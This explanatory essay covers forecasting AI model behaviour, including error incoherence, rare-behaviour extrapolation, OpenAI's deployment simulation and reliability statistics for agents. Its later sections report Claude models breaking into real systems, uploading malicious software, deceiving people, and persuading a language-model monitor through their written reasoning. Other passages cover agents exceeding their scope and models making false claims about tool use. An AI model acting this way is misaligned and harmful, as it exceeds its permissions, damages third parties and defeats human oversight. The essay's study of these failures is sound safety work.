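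This variance is also the best possible average Brier score for a forecaster who knows how often the model succeeds on each question but not what it will do this time. That score is 0 for the left-hand model, because the forecaster can predict every result, and 0.21 for the right-hand model, the same as for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

### When errors become less consistent

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes, such as its attitude to its own survival. For the software repairs, the error measure had the same form as in the table, with a 1 for each test the repaired program passed and a 0 for each test it failed. The main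 multiple-choice results used a related measure based on probabilities, but other versions of the measure gave similar results.

On all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found that errors were more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both.

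Incoherence didn't change consistently with model size. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose slightly with size, but the data were noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Among these, the larger ones had less bias and variance, but bias fell faster with size, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

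Averaging ten independent answers from the right-hand model in the table would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and leave the squared bias at 0.09, so incoherence would drop from 0.7 to about 0.19. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that the variance fell, as theory predicts. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because nobody can reset the world and try an action again. They expect variance to build up over a run if nothing corrects it, as it does in the position of the robot that never corrects its course.

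They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They say that consistent pursuit of a badly chosen goal is still a problem if training rewarded that goal.

### Two objections

Critics object that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, while a model that gets each question wrong once in a thousand tries has an incoherence of 0.999, although most people would call it extremely reliable. A model with the same error rate $q$ on every question has an incoherence of $1-q$ by the squared-error measure, so it becomes more "incoherent" as it improves. A high value therefore doesn't imply that a powerful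 agent would be unable to carry out a long plan.

This objection seems right, and the team has accepted part of it. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more "incoherent" as they reason longer. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" as its technical term, and the revised blog post applies the term to errors and distinguishes it from how often the models fail. One of the researchers publicly admitted that parts of the original post were sloppy but defended the main argument. According to that argument, a model that pursued a wrong goal would tend to fail the same way every time, so whether failures repeat is still evidence about that danger.

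The experiment doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Splitting the runs on each question at the median length controls for the question's overall difficulty, but a question may allow only one plausible short argument and several plausible long ones that lead to different answers. Longer runs would then vary more because of the question, whatever the model. A model that is unsure may also both write more and change its answer more often.

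The correlation is useful for prediction whatever its cause. An observer who sees an agent take unusually long over a task has some reason to expect that another run would fail differently. The team did this research in summer 2025 on models far behind today's, so the exact levels of incoherence probably no longer apply. The measure also requires a known right answer, which many real tasks don't have.

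### Forecasting success instead of actions

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes making this kind of forecast a research field. Its central idea is to predict "validity", meaning whatever the user cares about in the result, such as success or safety. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether the car will arrive safely, not each turn of the wheel. According to the paper, unpredictable actions can even be desirable, because people often use AI to get something they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

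An average success rate isn't enough for this purpose. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that have the same average success rate, 62.5%, but fail in different conditions. Suppose one fails only on winding roads and another fails at random. A passenger who checks the map can use the first safely on straight roads, but has no way to choose safe journeys with the second.

To find such conditions, researchers train an assessor, a separate model that predicts from a task's description whether the agent will succeed. The assessor learns from records of earlier tasks and their results, and operators can refuse tasks for which it predicts failure. An agent that always repeats its errors can still be hard to assess, because it may fail on the same tasks every time without any recognisable pattern that would help predict failure on new ones. The assessor needs such a pattern,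 and rerunning old tasks can't show whether one exists.

The paper also shows that predictability is different from quality. In one example, a language model sends customer complaints to one of five departments. A system that always chose the right department and a system that always chose a wrong one would both be perfectly predictable. The paper defines predictability as the chance that the best assessor correctly predicts whether the system will be right. It gives a system that chooses at random a predictability of 0.20, which seems too low by that definition, because an assessor that always predicted a mistake would be correct 80% of the time.

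Several of the same researchers have since worked on building and testing assessors. *PredictaBoard*, by Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, provides a shared test of how well assessors anticipate a language model's errors on individual prompts. The aim is to find a "safe zone" of prompts where people can rely on the model.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes a more ambitious method. It rates from 0 to 5 how much a task demands of each of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of a subject. A model's score for an ability is the level of difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. If a task demands level 4 reasoning and the model's score is 3, the model will probably fail. The researchers profiled 15 language models this way, and the method predicted success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

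According to Microsoft, this was better than traditional methods. How impressive 88% is also depends on how often always predicting success would be right. Unlike a plain success rate, the profiles show which ability a task demands too much of. A model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one, and the same profile can explain both results.

So far, the method mostly forecasts what a model can do. Safety also depends on what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and a very capable agent could complete a task by unacceptable means. A co-author's post, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, mentions extending the method to such tendencies as future work. This extension would be harder to test, because a tendency that appears only once in many thousands of runs may be missing from the records.

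## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur

A company that tests a new model on 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests. If the model then answers 100 million requests a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times a day. The company would need to test about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Researchers at Anthropic have therefore tried to extrapolate from small tests to rare cases, while OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use.

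### Elicitation probabilities

One answer shows only whether a model misbehaved that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it will show a specified behaviour. If a model complies with a request twice in 1,000 attempts and refuses the rest of the time, the request's elicitation probability is about 0.002, and a tester who asked only once would almost certainly have seen a refusal.

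Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger set of queries will usually contain some with higher values, and Jones and colleagues try to forecast how much higher. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
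3. Fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity. With 1,000 test queries, these scores range from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

If the fitted line is $\ln(1/n) = a\psi + b$, the forecast for the top 1 in $n$ queries is

$$Q(n) = \exp\!\left(-\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln n + b}{a}\right)\right).$$

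Suppose the top 1-in-100 query in a test has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has 0.01. For simplicity, the line in this invented example goes through just these two points.

| Rarity of the query | $-\ln p$ | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 (forecast) |
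| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

The score rises by about 0.41 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The developer should therefore expect about one query in 100,000 to produce the behaviour at least 13% of the time, although no test query produced it more than about 1% of the time.

The double logarithm keeps forecast probabilities between 0 and 1, because any score converts back to a probability in that range. The measured probability grew tenfold between the first two rows, and extending that growth directly would give a probability of 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10 at a million.

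The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which makes the line approximately straight. They give reasons to expect this type, but it remains an assumption for each new behaviour.

A developer may also want to know whether the behaviour will occur at all. If the model answers each of $n$ queries once, the chance of at least one occurrence is

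$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

The probability that at least one query elicits a behaviour can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, it is about 63%.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another language model, for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they saved computing time by measuring the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful text, which takes a single pass through the network.

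They compared the method with a simpler one, the log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, so $-\ln p$ has a log-normal distribution. The baseline's forecast for the extreme queries depends mostly on the many ordinary ones.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the highest elicitation probability, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
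| Forecasts of it that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of any occurrence, from 1,000 test queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Yet 72% of the new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method seems to give decent forecasts most of the time but sometimes very bad ones, and a developer can't tell beforehand which kind they have.

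Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the new method is biased towards overestimates. In a related experiment, this overestimation grew with the length of the extrapolation.

The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a telling keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from the higher probabilities involved. A hundred samples can hardly detect a probability far below 1%, which leaves less room to be wrong by several powers of ten.

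They also forecast how often ordinary instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions where no test instruction had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, against 0.18 for the baseline. The advantage is modest, and as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, nobody acted on the answers.

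All these experiments drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real users change how they ask, and people who want harmful answers adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. A test with one wording of each request is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

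Angell and colleagues also used a technique called importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities more efficiently. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and adjust how much each answer counts to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 500 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts as 1/500 of an occurrence. This gave the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With such estimates for 30% of a set of reworded requests, they could accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. The technique requires access to the model's weights.

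### Replaying conversations with a new model

A company that already runs a popular chatbot has a better source of test queries than another model's inventions. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI uses old ChatGPT conversations to forecast the behaviour of a new model. The procedure, called deployment simulation, works as follows:

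1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions count how often each known kind occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
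5. After release, count again in the same way in real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and none included file attachments or came from business accounts. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about what a tool returned.

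The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts one day before they first looked at the real rates. They applied the method to the earlier models retrospectively.

### What the simulation got right and wrong

The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. "Browser as calculator" means the model uses its browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched the web.

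| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Browser as calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of false claims about tools. For the calculator trick, it predicted a fall when the rate actually rose, and its forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given an error of only about a factor of three.

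Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation correctly forecast which rates would rise and which would fall. They used nine kinds of disallowed content for which OpenAI already had a test, made of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these and the difficult prompts for 7. In three of the difficult prompts' six misses, they forecast no change because they produced no extremist content from either the old or the new model.

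This is good evidence that replaying ordinary conversations is better than reusing difficult prompts, though only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. For the 14 smaller changes, replaying conversations was right 8 times and reusing difficult prompts 9 times.

The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates, with a coefficient of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a high correlation is weak evidence of accuracy here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that roughly identifies the common ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

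The main registered test compared the simulation with that same assumption, using a form of the logarithmic score. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know before the release which rates will change a lot, so when the simulation forecasts a large change, they have to decide whether the change is real or an error of the simulation.

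The researchers corrected two mistakes after they had seen the outcomes, and both corrections were unfavourable to their method. One mistake was a typo in the rate at which GPT-5.2 fabricated facts, which had made the assumption that rates would not change look less accurate than it was.

Models also rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests, which matters because a model that notices a test may behave better than it would in real use. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, but about 99 to 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

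The search for new kinds of misbehaviour would also have found the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

### Two sources of error

A simulation can be wrong because it doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs, or because people talk to the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by rerunning the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, using conversations that people had actually had with the model.

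Let $R$ be the real rate of some misbehaviour in the new model, $F$ the forecast from the old model's conversations, and $N$ the simulated rate from the new model's own conversations. Then

$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{N}{R} \times \frac{F}{N}.$$

The ratio $N/R$ measures environment fidelity. It compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so any difference comes from the simulation or from chance. The ratio $F/N$ measures the effect of changed conversations. Suppose the real rate $R$ is 20, the new model's own conversations give $N = 10$, and the old conversations give $F = 15$. The simulation halves the rate, and using the old conversations raises the estimate by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is only 25% too low.

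For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live service, and they have since fixed that software. OpenAI regards the source of the errors as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

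That optimism seems reasonable when one GPT-5 model replaces another. It may not apply to a model with important new abilities, because people would use it for things that don't appear in old conversations. Even for the same model, rates of misbehaviour drifted from week to week, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this drift may come from OpenAI's adjustments to its models after release. Forecasts will probably be better if they start from the most recent conversations.

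### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. If an old conversation ends with a request to repair a program, the new model may search files, run commands and contact a server, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time of the original conversation. Letting the unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test was meant to predict.

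Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then replayed about 120,000 coding conversations between OpenAI employees and GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still detect differences. A realistic simulation also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, although using GPT-5.4 itself to replay its conversations gave rates of misbehaviour close to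 the real ones.

### Tests with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to older models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

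Of these forecasts, 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. In Williams and colleagues' own comparison, WildChat forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Testing on WildChat also revealed the calculator trick in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. These results are surprisingly good given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

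For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as false claims about tools or about finished work, the forecasts' average error was about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Since nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses probably account for most of this difference. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little of the work that people now give to agents.

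Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which can show, for example, that the model knew a statement was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one such behaviour, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

They then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge objected to their responses. Eleven of these models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's set of artificial test conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This suggests that both methods measure a real difference between models, but perhaps only in how often they make ordinary mistakes. Nobody can check whether the rates are right without access to the other companies' private conversations.

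### Calculating rare outputs from a network's structure

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. Another approach is to study the network itself and work out how often it would fail, without having to observe a failure.

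The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has pursued this idea for several years. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains one reason. Developers could in principle train a model to minimise its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe. But if they estimate this probability from random samples and catastrophes are very rare, almost no sample will contain one, and training will be extremely slow.

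Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a language model's top choice, using tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and drew inputs at random from a precisely defined distribution. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on more than four billion inputs.

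Two approaches can estimate how often a model will produce a particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the search. Angell and colleagues later applied it to whole answers. The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal states. One version, called QLD, splits each internal state into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real states into over four billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many would produce the token. In a comparison, both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

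Wu and Hilton nevertheless saw a reason to work on methods that don't require finding an example of the behaviour. Suppose a program misbehaves only if SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns its input into one particular 256-bit number. Nobody has a practical way to find such an input, but because the function's outputs look random, we can still estimate the probability of misbehaviour at about $2^{-256}$. A network could have a rare failure that is similarly hard to find.

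In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison and found that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. QLD doesn't give estimates of zero, but it tends to overestimate the rarest events because it treats parts of the internal states as independent when they may not be.

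Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be the last of six stages, each reached by one in ten of the cases that reached the stage before. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate the probability of each step, and multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate for the rare event. Here each stage is an internal state closer to producing the token than the one before. The method had the smallest bias, but it relies on an assumed distribution of internal states and sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. QLD was still the better choice if underestimates are much worse than overestimates.

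Unlike the methods above, the one in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses no samples. It starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description, tracking averages, how the values vary together, and some finer features of their distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

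The networks in this experiment had random weights, however, and training creates structure that is much harder to summarise. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a collection of very small trained networks, including one with 432 parameters. For most of the larger networks in the collection, ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" just to match the accuracy of sampling without using samples. Current language models have many billions of parameters, so this approach is still very far from estimating their risks.

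Observers who see only a model's answers can also divide rare events into stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts instead of internal states. They started with random prompts, kept those that produced the longest answers, made small changes to them, and repeated the process. This let them estimate the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 prompts.

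Their prompts are token strings that a formula generates from random numbers, and few users would type anything like them. The probabilities allow a fair comparison between models, but as Eshra and colleagues point out, they don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

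## When rates are enough and when individual actions matter

A fire insurer only needs to know roughly how many houses will burn down this year, not which ones. This is enough because it insures thousands of houses, no single fire can bankrupt it, next year's fires will resemble last year's, and a fire in one town doesn't start one in another. An insurer whose customers all live on the same flood plain is much less safe, even if the average house floods no more often than the average house burns, because one flood can damage all the houses at once. For the owner of one house, a day's warning of a fire there would be more useful than the town's fire statistics.

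People who run learned agents face a similar choice between forecasting a rate and forecasting an individual action. The table compares three cases on five questions: the complaints agent described earlier, a self-driving car about to turn across a cycle lane, and an agent with permission to delete a company's database.

| | Complaints agent | Car about to turn | Agent that can delete a database |
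|---|---|---|---|
| How many similar decisions are there? | Thousands a day | Millions for the operator, one for the cyclist | A handful a year |
| Does harm add up, or can one action be ruinous? | It adds up | One turn can kill someone | One command can ruin the company |
| Do future situations resemble the tested ones? | Mostly, until the model or the products change | Mostly, except on unusual roads | Often not |
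| Do runs fail independently? | Mostly, unless an update affects every conversation | Not if all the cars share a software fault | Not if copies share a misunderstanding |
| Can anyone act on a forecast in time? | The shop can correct a refund later | Only in the last second or two | Only before the command runs |
| Forecast needed | Mainly the rate | Rate for the regulator, action for the cyclist | Mainly the action |

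A single system, such as a self-driving car, may need forecasts of both its overall rates and its individual actions. A regulator deciding whether to license the car wants to know how many injuries it causes per million miles. A cyclist beside it wants to know whether it will turn now, and knowing that only 5% of cars turn at that junction doesn't answer that. A car's indicator light already provides this second kind of forecast, but it has to come on early enough for the cyclist to react. At 30 km/h a car covers about 8 metres a second, so even an accurate signal is useless if it comes on as the wheels turn.

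### The price of a mistake

Suppose 1% of the complaints agent's refunds are wrong, each mistake costs the shop €40, and a human check that catches it costs €2. The average loss per refund is €0.40, so checking every refund would cost more than it saves. Over 100,000 refunds, the shop can expect to lose about €40,000, give or take €2,500 if the mistakes are independent, and it can budget for this.

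If $p$ is the chance that an action is harmful, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of a check, it pays to check every action when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

For the refunds, this threshold is 5%. For the other agent, suppose a wrongly deleted database costs €5 million. The threshold is then one in 2.5 million, and somebody should check every deletion beforehand unless the operator is confident that the rate is lower. Average losses also understate the problem when one mistake can end the business. A company with a 99.9% chance of surviving each deletion has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand.

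An operator who knows only the overall rate has to check everything or nothing. Forecasts for individual cases let the operator check only the riskiest ones, so they can be useful even for the complaints agent. If half of its wrong refunds came from an identifiable 2% of conversations, a quarter of the refunds in those conversations would be wrong. Checking only those refunds would cost €4,000 per 100,000 refunds and save about €20,000.

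A check on individual actions must come before the action, and it can still fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a human. Another Anthropic classifier judges actions in the company's coding product one at a time. Anthropic tested it on the records of three real break-ins by its models and found that it would have denied 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and 7% in the third. The third figure may be lower because that run looked like an ordinary security exercise.

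### What a clean test record can show

An operator who wants to skip the check on deletions would have to show that harmful ones are rarer than one in 2.5 million. The obvious way is to run the agent many times and count the failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

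After $n$ runs without a failure, statisticians use $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

A company that sees no failures in 3,000 runs can only rule out failure rates above one in 1,000. A million uses could still produce anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures, and the company cannot tell from the test where in that range the number will fall. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would have raised the bound to about one in 630. The operator of the deletion agent would need 7.5 million runs without a failure, each giving the agent a realistic reason to delete something.

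In 1993 the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini analyzed this problem for the software in passenger jets, where the target for some functions is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. By the formula above, a test to show that the software meets this target would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

They also asked what a clean record implies about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has a probability of

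$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

of lasting another $s$ hours. A year without failure therefore gives only an even chance of a second one. By the same formula, an agent with 3,000 clean runs has a 0.3% chance of getting through its next million without a failure. This is surely too pessimistic for most products, because their makers have other reasons to trust them. But then the confidence comes from those other reasons, and the test has added very little to it.

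Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A large commercial fleet can do it much faster, but after each major software change, the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence. The problem is worse for language models, because their makers replace them every few months.

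### A rate of what?

All of this assumes that the tested runs resemble the ones that matter. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. The incidents involved seven runs, from which one can calculate very different rates.

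- Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no other cases as severe. That makes about one run in 69 million.
- Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs come from the incidents found there, or roughly one in 23,500.
- Anthropic later simulated the kind of situation that led to the incidents, with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs.

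The first figure is reassuring for someone who uses Claude to write letters, but someone about to give Mythos 5 an impossible hacking exercise with unclear permissions has reason to worry about the last one. An automated auditor was steering those runs towards misbehaviour, which probably raised the figure but doesn't remove the concern. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use, so nobody can combine these numbers into a single rate for deployment.

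The company's tests before release had not included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules. Running the old tests more times would have lowered the $3/n$ bound but would not have made the incidents less likely.

### Safeguards and copies that fail together

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one such attempt in 1,000. If the agent and monitor fail independently, a harmful deletion gets through once in a million tasks, and a few thousand tests of each are enough to support that estimate.

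Independence is hard to achieve, though. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would explain, probably because some inputs are hard for everybody.

The standard reply is to put the shared failures into the calculation. In a model that nuclear engineers use, a share $\beta$ of failures affects all the safeguards at once. If each of two safeguards fails with probability $p$, the chance that both fail is about

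$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p$ = 0.001 and $\beta$ = 0.1, this is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than independent failures.

For an AI system that monitors another one, $\beta$ might be much higher than 0.1. In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. When Anthropic showed the record to one of its monitors, which was also built on a language model, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the written reasoning persuaded it too. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the incident with an unreleased research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model wrote about the harm it had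 done.

Copies of one model are even less independent than two different programs. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, the company will see about one failure a day. If they all fail together because they share a weakness, there may be no failures for 27 years and then 10,000 in one day. The average rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a year of testing would probably find nothing wrong.

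Failures by real agents can cluster in one model. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, which all attacked the same real company because it shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. A test by AISI, the British institute, had a similar pattern. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents went beyond the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, across seven models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, which leaves one among the other six models' 79 runs. The average of 8% therefore greatly understates the rate for Mythos 5 (21%) and greatly overstates the rate for the other models (about 1%).

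Clustering of this sort also weakens the $3/n$ bound. If a test consists of groups of $m$ similar runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures within a group, then $n$ runs are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs were really 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks, with $\rho$ = 0.5. They are worth about 194 runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. The trouble is that somebody has to supply $\rho$, and a test without failures contains no information about how failures cluster. The same goes for $\beta$ and for any shared weakness that has not yet caused a failure.

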